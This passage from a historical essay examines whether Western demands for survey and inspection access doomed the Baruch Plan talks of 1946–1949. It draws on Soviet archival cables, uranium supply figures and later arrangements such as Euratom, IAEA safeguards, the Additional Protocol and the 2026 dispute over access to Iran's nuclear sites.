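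Groves was right about the obstacles. Gordin finds that the shortage of uranium and the ruined state of heavy industry did slow the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves made three mistakes:

- He thought cost would limit the Soviet Union, and it did not. In 1946 the government spent 196 million roubles on Combine No. 6, more than on any other plant in the programme in the first quarter, to mine ore that other countries would have left in the ground.
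- He did not count on Saxony. Zeman writes that in August 1945 nobody knew it had the richest uranium deposits in Europe.
- He seems to have left Soviet spies out of his reckoning, although he knew more about them than almost anyone.

Other American forecasts were closer, though they also put the first Soviet bomb too late. The CIA quotes an October 1946 estimate that it would come between 1950 and 1953, which analysts kept without major changes until the test. Underestimates of Soviet uranium supplies lasted even longer. In December 1950, at the UN General Assembly's *323rd Plenary Meeting* (1950), the British delegate Gladwyn Jebb spoke of the "small amounts of uranium" Moscow had been able to extort from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet officials were then planning for Wismut alone to produce 1,250 tonnes a year.

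### What control of ore would have done to the Soviet programme

The captured oxide contained at most about 85 tonnes of uranium. Together with the 1946 supply, it gave the Soviet Union about 186 tonnes on paper, close to the 200 that Kurchatov wanted for his first two reactors. Milling losses must have made the real amount smaller. Even so, an agency that took over the mines early in 1947 would have been almost too late to stop the first reactor load, unless it also took the ore and oxide already in store. The majority plan would have given it ownership of these stocks too, but a government could hide a stockpile much more easily than a mine.

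International control of uranium would have hurt the Soviet programme more once its plutonium reactor was running. The reactor, at Chelyabinsk-40, started in June 1948 with about 150 tonnes of uranium, mostly from the captured stock and the Czech and German mines. In January 1949 corroded aluminium tubes leaked water into the reactor, and its operators had to shut it down. The safe remedy was to drop all the fuel into the water basin below. This would have damaged many of the blocks, and there was not enough fresh uranium for a second load, so Beria, Kurchatov and two other leaders chose to save the fuel. Over 39 days workers, including thousands of prisoners by one engineer's account, lifted out 39,000 radioactive blocks and sorted them by hand. Nobody has published a count of the prisoners who fell ill or died.

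A programme with any reserve would not have needed to do this. If an international agency had been rationing Czech and German ore from 1947, the Soviet Union might still have built a first bomb, perhaps somewhat later, but it would have struggled to make many more. Rationing would have hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States, which would still have had its bombs.

Most of the uranium at stake also lay outside Soviet territory. Soviet delegates could say that foreigners had no right to own mines in Tajikistan, but Soviet sovereignty did not extend to Saxony, which the Soviet Union held as an occupying power, or to Jáchymov, whose ore it bought under a treaty. An agency that controlled only the foreign mines would have cut off 62 per cent of the 1946 supply without sending geologists into the Soviet Union.

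### How long uranium stayed scarce

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had relied on what was already known about the world's uranium deposits when it judged that control of ore was manageable. In February 1948 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American programme, still depended mainly on foreign ore richer than any in the United States. Its *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948) stated that wartime prospectors had found very low-grade deposits at home, but that using them required solutions to "difficult and complex research and industrial problems".

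Less than two years later its general manager, Carroll Wilson, announced that the supply was assured. He credited new processes for the low-grade ores of the Colorado plateau, the Otago Daily Times reported in *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects* (1949). If war cut off Congo and Canadian ore, he said, the United States could go on making bombs with its own. In 1951 McKelvey, Page and colleagues, in *Domestic Resources of Uranium and Thorium*, still expected the country to import most of its supply as long as industry relied on ore richer than 0.1 per cent. They estimated known American reserves of that grade at only 2,800 short tons of uranium. But they counted about 1.5 million tons in poorer rock, mostly black shale and phosphate, that could support large-scale production in an emergency.

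In the 1950s Soviet geologists began to search for uranium from trains and aircraft with gamma-ray detectors, and they found large deposits in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. By the mid-1960s estimated domestic reserves had reached 265,000 tonnes, nearly 190 times the figure for January 1947.

An international agency could not have searched Soviet territory from the air in 1946, because the American airborne instruments were experimental until about 1950. McKelvey and colleagues put the cost of the method at roughly $15 per square mile, or about $130 million for the whole Soviet Union. It did not work where the ground rose and fell by more than 700 feet, so it would have been little use over the mountains where many Central Asian mines lay.

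The consultants were therefore wrong about uranium in the long run. But the Soviet Union was short of uranium during the talks, and control of ore would have been most effective then.

### How credible was the strategic objection?

This record makes Vyshinsky's complaint that inspectors would map Soviet military targets more believable than it sounded in 1948. Two of the three closed towns were in the Urals, among the tank and steel works he wanted to protect, so a search for hidden reactors would have taken surveyors through a center of the armaments industry. The Soviet government also exiled freed prisoners to stop them from naming a town, which shows that its concern for secrecy was real.

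Even the quantity of ore was a military secret. Medvedev writes that the reactor lowered the uranium-235 in its fuel from 0.71 to 0.69 per cent, which is 30 kg in a load of 150 tonnes. A reactor of this type makes very roughly 0.8 kg of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium-235 it uses up, so one load yielded about 24 kg of plutonium, enough for four bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Anyone who knew how much uranium the Soviet Union had could therefore estimate the largest arsenal it could build. In 1947 that would have been a few bombs, and a government facing an armed rival had good reason to hide that weakness.

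A survey would first have exposed the uranium mines and the plutonium plant, which a control treaty would have taken over or shut down anyway. Vyshinsky could not list them among the things the Soviet Union was entitled to protect, so he spoke of heavy industry and armaments. Gromyko's own inspection plan of June 1947 would have exposed the labour camps too. Unless the NKVD had moved them out beforehand, inspectors would have met the prisoners and the detained Moldavians on their first visit to Combine No. 6.

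The Soviet government's good reason to refuse a survey does not prove that the survey demand decided its rejection of international control. A Soviet government that wanted the bomb would also have refused to hand over its declared mines, even if no foreigner had asked to search for hidden ones, because losing the ore would also have stopped the programme. Stalin signed the order to build Chelyabinsk-40 and Sverdlovsk-44 on 23 March 1946, nearly three months before Baruch asked the UN for access to any country's territory.

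## Archives and historians: did access demands doom agreement?

If the demand for access decided the outcome, Soviet leaders should have complained about surveyors and inspectors in their private correspondence, and they should have become readier to sign when offered a plan that opened less of their country. The Soviet papers published so far only weakly support the first prediction. Nobody can properly test the second, because the majority never offered a plan with smaller survey rights.

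### What Soviet officials wrote to each other

In 2020 the historian David Holloway introduced eleven documents from Stalin's personal papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Ten date from 27 October to 19 December 1946, and the last is from November 1948. None is from 1947, when the Soviet government put forward its own inspection plan. The documents concern diplomacy, so historians can learn little from them about what the managers of the bomb project thought of foreign visitors.

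Holloway starts with an earlier letter, which the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn (spelled Skobeltzyn in UN records), a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October 1946. Skobeltsyn complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification and control. He wanted the delegation to take a more active part.

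Skobeltsyn was worried about appearances, and his letter does not show that he wanted foreigners let into Soviet plants. But one of his two readers ran the bomb project, and Skobeltsyn evidently thought he could recommend engaging with control without alarming him. Skobeltsyn distrusted the people who would run the control system. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) quotes his remark of the same year that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American".

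Just over two weeks after the letter, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day, 29 October, Molotov proposed general disarmament and a ban on atomic weapons to the General Assembly in four points. None of them mentioned inspection, and American delegates and newspapers attacked the omission. On 7 November, Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, proposed a fifth point to answer the criticism. It called for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with "special inspection bodies" to check both disarmament and the atomic ban. He reminded Stalin, who used the name Druzhkov in these cables, that earlier Soviet disarmament drafts had also included permanent control commissions and inspectors.

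Two days later Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, agreed, with one reservation. Control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant", he wrote, but control of ordinary arms should stop once the reductions were complete, because continuing it would not be to the Soviet advantage. A second translation, *Telegram of the President of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, has the same meaning. Stalin also suggested that Molotov adopt the American wording on inspection and present the result as a joint Russian-American proposal.

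This exchange complicates the simple claim that access demands doomed agreement. In private, Stalin did not rule out permanent international control of atomic energy, but he objected to lasting inspection of the army and its weapons, much as Vyshinsky would object in 1948 to inspectors mapping armaments works. If that was his real limit, he would probably have objected most to the majority plan's searches outside declared atomic sites.

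However, Stalin was approving one sentence in a resolution. Neither man discussed who the inspectors would be, where they could travel or who would own the uranium, and Molotov wrote that more specific proposals would have to follow. On 25 November, in *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), Molotov divided the control body into two commissions, a temporary one for ordinary arms and a permanent one for the atomic ban. He advised removing the words that showed the first was temporary, since they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. Stalin replied, "I agree." So the two men were ready to sound keener on inspecting ordinary arms than they were, but their public and private wording on atomic control did not differ in this way.

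General wording was easy to agree on. On 14 December a committee of the whole General Assembly unanimously adopted a disarmament resolution that contained most of Molotov's language. In the same week Gromyko sent Moscow the much more detailed text that Baruch wanted in the Commission's first report (Gromyko, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). It would give the Authority's representatives a right of unhindered entry and forbid national and local officials to obstruct them. Gromyko forwarded the text without comment. A diplomat would not necessarily argue in a covering telegram, so his silence proves little, but Stalin's papers contain no angry reply to the clause either.

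### The quota directive of November 1948

The latest document is the most hostile to control. In autumn 1948 Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that quotas for ore and fuel would offer a way out of the deadlock. But the *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), drawn up in Moscow that November and marked "approved" by hand, instructed the Soviet delegation to discuss quotas only in an exploratory way, without agreeing to any, and to use the discussion to find out what the other powers wanted.

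The drafters argued that quotas made no sense before a ban on atomic weapons, because they did not address the military use of atomic energy. They warned that talk of quotas would also give the British and Americans an opening to demand an international body with control over Soviet atomic affairs, which would certainly become their tool against the Soviet Union. They called it a mistake to regard quotas as constructive, or as a way of fighting the Western plan for an agency with "proprietary rights". They were presumably correcting colleagues who had taken Vyshinsky's idea seriously.

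In public, Vyshinsky's offer seemed to show that the Soviet government would accept outside limits on its economy if a treaty fixed them. The directive shows that in private the government did not want those limits, at least until the Americans had given up the bomb. A Western delegation that had taken up the quota idea in good faith would probably have negotiated for a long time without reaching an agreement.

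The directive gives the access claim some support, because its drafters objected to foreign control on Soviet territory. But they did not mention surveys or the exposure of secret places. They complained about ownership and about who would direct the agency, and a handwritten insertion links the second complaint to the American monopoly. According to the added words, the agency would become a tool while there was no ban and the British and Americans had "a large quantity of atomic bombs".

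### Stalin's own bomb

The simplest rival explanation is that Stalin had decided to have atomic weapons whatever the UN did. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway thinks that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely because they also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. That gave them reason to criticise the Baruch Plan and present as coherent an alternative as possible. Wu had reached much the same conclusion in 1972 without any Soviet papers.

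Gromyko agreed forty years later. In a remark that the Wilson Center quotes from a book by his son, he said he was certain that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko was a diplomat who had no part in running the bomb project, and he was speaking with hindsight. Still, the remark reflects poorly on him, since it implies that he spent two years offering an agreement that his own leader did not want. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. On that account, Stalin's decision rested partly on a sensible forecast about the Americans.

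Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study to draw lessons for governing later technologies, including artificial intelligence. Relying mostly on other historians' work, they conclude that Stalin feared neither the bomb's destructive effects nor an arms race, and thought he could catch up or make up the difference with larger conventional forces. He regarded scientific exchange mainly as a way to extract American knowledge. When the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how the bomb had been made, the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed.

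The weakness in this explanation is that a government can build a weapon and still be willing to give it up in an agreement. The US stockpile also grew during the talks, from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, so if building bombs proves that a government was insincere, neither side was sincere. Holloway's collection contains no document in which Stalin or Beria considered what terms might justify stopping, or ruled out stopping on any terms. Such a document would settle the matter. Without one, Gromyko's testimony and the pace of the Soviet programme make it much more likely that the decision to build the bomb was fixed.

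### American terms

Other critics blamed the order of the American plan's demands. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made this argument to the president in July 1946, and it caused a public row that September. Wallace thought the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Washington was "asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately", and would decide afterwards whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped the process after the survey with little loss to itself.

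They go too far in saying that the United States would not have reciprocated at that stage. The survey was to be worldwide, so geologists would have examined American deposits as well, though not the bombs or the plants that made them.

Wallace treated access and timing as parts of one objection. He argued that the survey was unacceptable to Moscow because it came while the Americans still had their bombs, and that the same geologists might have been tolerable some years later. Two pieces of Soviet evidence favour his account over the view that Moscow could never have admitted surveyors. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, devoted its first detailed attack on the plan to the stages, and asked why the Americans would be allowed to go on making bombs. The same connection was made in private in 1948, in a handwritten insertion in the quota directive.

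Soviet leaders cared about the veto in private too. In his cable of 9 November 1946, Stalin treated the instructions on when to use it as an internal matter and told Molotov to stress in speeches that the Soviet Union had never misused it. Zaidi and Dafoe still agree with Acheson that the veto over punishment hardly mattered. They suspect that Baruch had oversold the veto's importance to the American public and could no longer compromise.

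According to the Energy Department history published by OSTI, its technical information office, American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages, and the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. Without such concessions, the explanation is hard to test, because nobody knows how Moscow would have answered a better timetable. Vyshinsky's move towards simultaneous treaties in 1948 suggests some interest in the question, but the quota directive is a reason not to read too much into his speeches.

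### Distrust and the fear of attack

The talks also took place while the wartime alliance was breaking up. Zaidi and Dafoe list quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, the discovery of Soviet atomic spies, and Truman's cancellation of the Lend-Lease wartime aid programme, which may have hardened Soviet attitudes. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy.

Distrust made inspection riskier for the side being inspected. A map of Soviet reactors could have helped an enemy bomb them, and some Americans wanted to do so. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting atomic weapons. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Soviet officials who read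 such proposals had reason to doubt that international surveyors would protect them.

Gromyko rejected the American plan in July 1946, but the best-known public calls for preventive war date from 1947 onwards. Fear of attack therefore helps explain Vyshinsky's 1948 speech more than the first Soviet replies. Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war, and the American public was tired of war.

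### A society that could not open

Other writers thought the obstacle was more basic than any clause. In *International Control of Atomic Energy*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Oppenheimer (1948) wrote of the "frustrations and sorrows" of the negotiations. He attributed them to the plan's need for openness about technical work and policy, which a state that governed through secrecy could not easily give. He did not think his own side blameless. In *The Open Mind*, a lecture he gave that December, republished by Reader Supported News, he said that the excellence of the American proposals had not quite quieted "the uneasy conscience".

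The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had held a stronger view since the war. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project before anyone used the weapon. He wanted a complete exchange of information, with some guarantee of common security. Roosevelt left their meeting thinking mainly that Bohr might be a security risk. Bohr made his case publicly in June 1950 in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), arguing that civilisation could not survive without a radical adjustment of relations between countries.

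Baruch's proposal for the United States put control first and Gromyko's for the Soviet Union put a ban first, but Bohr wanted openness before either. He refused to sign the Stockholm Appeal, a 1950 petition to outlaw atomic weapons. The historian Finn Aaserud, in NDTV's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, explains that Bohr insisted on a full exchange of information first. In a 1964 essay quoted by the blogger johnw, Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr thought effective control impossible without "a very open world" and "made this quite absolute".

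The historian Larry Gerber reached a related conclusion in a 1982 article on the Baruch Plan and the origins of the Cold War. He saw the plan as part of a wider American effort to build an open, liberal world order. On that reading, Baruch's changes to the Acheson–Lilienthal version mattered less than his critics supposed, because that version also assumed a kind of world that Soviet leaders did not want to join.

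People who say that American access demands doomed agreement usually imply that milder demands might have succeeded. Bohr thought that milder demands would not have produced control, and that the Soviet Union would have had to become a different sort of country. If he was right, no redrafting could have rescued the plan. The Soviet treatment of his open letter fits his view. Suvorov's *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (1985) introduced the letter's first publication in Russian, thirty-five years after Bohr wrote it.

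Bohr's hope that an early approach to Stalin would have brought cooperation is harder to defend. Stalin's spies had told him about the American project before Bohr met Roosevelt, so a formal disclosure would have been more a gesture of trust than news. Nobody knows how Stalin would have responded, but he saw scientific exchange as a source of American secrets, which makes cooperation seem less likely.

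### Why more trust might have needed less access

Zaidi and Dafoe state the access problem in general terms, using work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Monitoring that is thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Let *a* be the least access that would have made the United States feel safe, and *b* the most that the Soviet Union would have allowed. The two could agree on monitoring only if

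*a* ≤ *b*.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied this condition in the 1940s. The record gives some idea of both *a* and *b*. On paper, the Soviet *b* came to include permanent control bodies in November 1946 and regular inspection of declared mines and plants in June 1947. The majority's *a* always included searches for undeclared sites. The gap was therefore mostly about searches, and this is the best evidence that access demands doomed agreement.

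But neither value was fixed. A government that distrusts its rival wants to see more and is willing to show less, so the quarrels of 1945 and 1946 raised *a* and lowered *b*. The American bombs probably lowered *b* too, since they made it more dangerous to give away a list of Soviet targets. Distrust and the stages may therefore have hurt the chances of agreement by changing *a* and *b*. If so, a historian who counts them as causes separate from access counts part of the same effect twice.

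The evidence for *b* is also weak. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Stalin firmly opposed foreign missions in the Soviet Union, including missions for inspection. They cite Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, a history of American policy whose second edition came out in 1988, before historians could work in the Soviet archives. The claim may well be correct, but Stalin's cable of 9 November shows that he was at least willing to endorse the principle of permanent inspection. The cable does not show whether he would have admitted inspectors in practice.

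### Necessary and sufficient causes

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. Access demands could have "doomed" agreement as a necessary cause, if the talks would have succeeded without them, or as a sufficient cause, if they would have wrecked the talks even with every other dispute settled.

The negotiations would almost certainly have failed even without the access demands. Without surveys, the Baruch Plan would still have taken over the declared Soviet mines and so stopped the Soviet bomb programme. Neither Gromyko's later judgement nor the 1948 directive suggests that Moscow would have accepted that.

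It is less clear whether the access demands alone would have prevented agreement. Suppose Stalin had been willing to trade his bomb programme for a fair timetable, and the Americans had offered one but still insisted on searching the whole country. He might have refused in order to keep inspectors out of his armaments works and camps. His dislike of lasting inspection of conventional arms suggests as much. But a Stalin willing to make that trade would have negotiated differently, and no document shows how much of the country he would have opened.

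American policy alone may have been enough to prevent agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that Baruch and his team wanted only a deal in which the United States made no substantial compromise, and that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating for propaganda. They say the same of Moscow. This may be too harsh on the working delegates, who spent 1947 drafting detailed rules on warrants and travel papers that would have bound American officials too. But if it is true of the people who made policy, the United States might have set new conditions even if the Soviets had accepted surveys.

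### Counterfactuals the evidence cannot settle

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have been enough and only radically different circumstances might have led to atomic control. They admit that they have only one case, so nobody can rerun it with one condition changed. The table compares some of the proposed changes with the evidence.

| Change | Who raised it | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
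| The Allies tell Stalin about the bomb in 1944 | Bohr | Roosevelt and Churchill refused; Stalin already knew from spies |
| Stalin dies in autumn 1945 | The historian Vladislav Zubok, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe | Stalin largely made atomic policy himself; his successors' views in 1945 are a guess |
| The survey waits until the Americans start giving up their bombs | Follows from Wallace's criticism | Nobody offered it; Soviet complaints about stages suggest that it would have helped somewhat |
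| The two powers have equal armies and arsenals | Zaidi and Dafoe | A symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find; no such moment came in the 1940s |

The case for the third change is stronger than for the others because it requires only a different American offer, with no change of leaders or armies. But by itself, it could have shown at most whether Moscow would discuss surveys seriously. Reaching an agreement would still have required persuading Stalin to stop building the bomb.

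The papers behind Gromyko's instructions to present the June 1947 inspection plan could narrow the uncertainty a good deal. They would presumably show whether Moscow had prepared for inspectors to arrive or had told him what to do if the Americans accepted. The fifth point of November 1946 began as an answer to hostile newspapers. If the 1947 plan began the same way, the Soviet Union never meant its most generous offer on access to be accepted, and the size of the survey demand made little difference to the result.

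## Later control agreements: what states accepted

The majority plan never took effect, but over the next fifty years states signed several agreements that contained parts of it. If access demands caused the talks of 1946–1949 to fail, we would expect Moscow to have signed later agreements only after those demands shrank.

| Agreement | Who owned what | Where outsiders could go | What protected secrets |
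|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom treaty, 1957 | Community: enriched uranium and plutonium. Members and companies: mines, ore, plants | Wherever people handled civil nuclear material | Exemption for military material |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements, from 1971 | States and companies, as before | Agreed points in declared plants | Limits on routine visits; a state could reject individual inspectors |
| US–Soviet missile treaty, 1987 | Each side, which destroyed its own missiles | Listed bases; one factory gate in each country | No entry to unlisted places |
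| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | States and companies, as before | Any place that another member challenged | Managed access |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | States and companies, as before | Also mines, other buildings on nuclear sites and some undeclared places | Managed access |

### Euratom: common fuel, national mines

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, came closest to the ownership that Baruch wanted. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed its treaty in March 1957. Under the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), "special fissile materials", chiefly enriched uranium and plutonium, belong to the Community. National law governs ownership of everything else, including the mines.

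The Community has a weaker claim on ore. A mining company must offer its output to the Euratom Supply Agency, a Community office, before using, selling or storing it. If the Agency accepts, it buys the ore and becomes the owner. If it declines, the company may process the ore and offer the product instead, or ask permission to sell abroad on terms no better for the buyer than those it offered the Agency. The European Union's text also gives the Agency the sole right to conclude supply contracts and requires it to divide scarce material in proportion to orders.

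The Community's ownership of the fuel changes less for the company using it than it seems to. Suppose a company produces enriched uranium worth €30 million. The Community becomes the owner, and the company is credited with €30 million in a special account. Because the company keeps the fuel for its reactor, it is also debited €30 million, so neither side pays anything. If the fuel then loses €5 million in value, the company bears the loss, as an ordinary owner would. It also has an unlimited right to use and consume the fuel, subject mainly to safeguards, the Agency's option and safety rules.

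France pressed hardest for common ownership. Deschamps, in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, thinks France mainly wanted to prevent an independent German atomic industry and secure cheap material for its own plants. German industry disliked the state control this implied. According to Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, the Germans also suspected that common ownership would help others control and spy on their nuclear work. Franz-Josef Strauss, the German minister for atomic energy, argued for free enterprise but admitted privately that he largely wanted to keep the option of German nuclear weapons. His case shows that an economic objection to control, like those Gromyko and Vyshinsky made, can hide a military motive.

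American pressure was decisive. In May 1956 the State Department told the six governments that Euratom needed authority over fuel "as complete as if Euratom owned fuel", and that American cooperation would be difficult without it. The Germans also feared that Washington might make a separate deal with France. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted West Germany tied to its western neighbours, and his government wanted the Common Market, which the six were also negotiating. In February 1957 he accepted common ownership in return for the clause on unlimited use, and the six limited ownership to special fissile materials. France had already conceded that members could buy elsewhere if Euratom's supplies were too small or too expensive.

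France would join only if Euratom left French weapons research unsupervised, according to CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration. Euratom's safeguards therefore do not cover material that a member is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment. In 1954 West Germany had renounced making atomic weapons on its territory, so it accepted inspection of its whole nuclear industry, while France kept part of its own closed. The majority plan of 1947 had expressly refused such an exemption for military land.

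The inspectors' rights are otherwise strong. The Commission, the Community's executive, has to consult a state only before an inspector's first visit. Under the European Union's safeguards chapter, an inspector may at all times enter any place, see any data and question anyone whose work involves the material. The state can send an escort, who must not delay him. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the president of the Community's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. Once an order is issued, national authorities must get the inspector in. The UN delegates of 1947 had struggled over which court could issue a warrant that a government would obey, and here six governments accepted an international court.

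These inspection rights also cover ore and natural uranium, which the Community does not own. Euratom's inspectors therefore do not rely on ownership, which counts against the majority's claim that control of declared material required it. The treaty gives them much less help in finding hidden mines. Members report each year on prospecting and probable reserves. The Commission can pay for prospecting but cannot send geologists to search. A member that badly neglects its deposits can lose equal access to other members' ore.

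Members could also trust the body that inspected them more than Moscow could have trusted a UN agency. They ran that body jointly, and the Council of their governments can change the rules on ownership and safeguards only by unanimous vote, so no majority could tighten those rules against one member's will.

Uranium soon became plentiful, and Skogmar concludes that some of the property and supply clauses fell out of use while the safeguards worked. The Euratom Supply Agency (2025) still lists the option and the exclusive contracting right among its powers. But the European Union now imports all the fresh uranium it uses, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*, so the option now covers little ore.

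### Safeguards that began after the mine

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divided its members into five states that had nuclear weapons and the rest, which promised not to acquire them. Only the rest had to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and no property changed ownership. The model for their agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

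The main controls begin when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Mines and ore mills fall outside them, although a state must report certain exports and imports of uranium concentrate. Under these rules, no inspector would have been at the mine to notice the 1 per cent diversion calculated in the section on ownership, and the missing ten tonnes would never have entered the accounts.

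Inside declared plants the method is bookkeeping with physical checks. For each area of a plant and each period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a fuel factory starts with 500 kg, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and has 507 kg left, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors must judge whether measurement error explains the gap. They take samples, seal containers and install cameras to check the operator's figures. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/214*, Iran's safeguards agreement, provides for measurements at "strategic points" and concentrates checks on the stages involving material that could most readily be made into weapons.

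West Germany and Japan wanted narrow inspection rules because they feared inspectors would pass trade secrets to competitors, including companies in weapon states that faced no such inspections. Routine visits therefore cover only the agreed points and the records. A state can reject an individual inspector, and it can ask the IAEA to study sensitive designs on the state's premises instead of taking copies away.

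This arrangement resembled Gromyko's plan of June 1947, with regular checks of declared plants and special inspections elsewhere if doubts arose. It also had the weakness the UN majority had identified. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had regularly visited. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which did not force it to comply.

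### The Additional Protocol and the return of the mines

The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, date the work of its negotiating committee to 1996 and 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report the location, status and capacity of its uranium mines and concentration plants, and the country's total production. It must also provide a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it. The state does not have to account for every tonne of ore, so the protocol brought the mines back into view without the mine-by-mine control that the UN delegates had wanted in 1947.

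Inspectors can visit a declared mine, usually with 24 hours' notice, to check for undeclared nuclear activity. On a nuclear site they are already inspecting, two hours' notice can be enough. They can also ask to take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a wall, at a place the state has not declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, for example at a neighbouring location.

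The protocol does not provide for a national survey. Inspectors may not check every declaration mechanically, and they need the approval of the IAEA's governing board before sampling air or water across a wide area to look for hidden plants. At the state's request, they must accept arrangements that protect commercial secrets and information useful to weapon-makers.

Weapon states gave up less. The UK government (2024) agreed in its protocol to report only the mines and concentration plants that produce for a state without nuclear weapons. The American proposals of 1946 had also covered American ore and plants.

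### Iran: inspection under threat of attack

Iran's safeguards agreement took effect in 1974. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. The second period followed its 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, which limited its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Although its government distrusted the West, Iran agreed to let the IAEA monitor its uranium concentrate for 25 years.

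The 2015 agreement also covered suspected undeclared sites, on which the Soviet offer of 1947 had been vague. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a dispute over access. If they failed, a commission of the seven governments and the European Union had seven days to decide, by five votes out of eight if necessary, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran thus accepted that it could be outvoted on access even with Russian and Chinese support, though the process could take up to 24 days. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

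Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. The IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since the first strikes. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were to visit it the next day, when the attacks began. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where it was, according to Libnanews, in *Iran* (2026). They had also lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Measured against the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb, that is

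440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 bombs' worth, if Iran enriched it further.

Iranian officials give several reasons for keeping inspectors out. In July the parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, pointed to a law that limits them to the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran (ANI, *Iran Denies IAEA Access to Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026). In November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, demanded a permanent end to the war before any inspections, and said he suspected that the IAEA wanted them to measure the effect of American weapons (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Reza Najafi, Iran's representative in Vienna, said that inspections would never return to their earlier level (Jawa Pos, *Iran*). Later that month the head of Iran's atomic agency argued that the IAEA could not demand inspections of threatened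 or bombed sites without condemning the attacks (UA.News, *Iran sets condition for IAEA inspections of nuclear sites*).

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA board on 19 November. They said no technical reason prevented access, Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had already told the Security Council that access was Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). He has also proposed gradual steps, which a frightened government might accept more easily than a full return of inspectors.

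Iran's complaint resembles Vyshinsky's claim that inspectors would draw a map of targets. One part of the complaint is weaker because an exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed the one at Fordow in 2009, before inspectors had visited either. But Gharibabadi's narrower worry is reasonable, because the inspectors report to a board on which the United States sits, and an honest account of the damage would help anyone planning another strike.

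Iran's refusal, like a refusal at the closed military zone in the section on surveys, does not show whether Iran is hiding uranium or protecting itself. The attacks also led Iran to close places it had already opened to inspectors.

### Open Skies and the missile treaty

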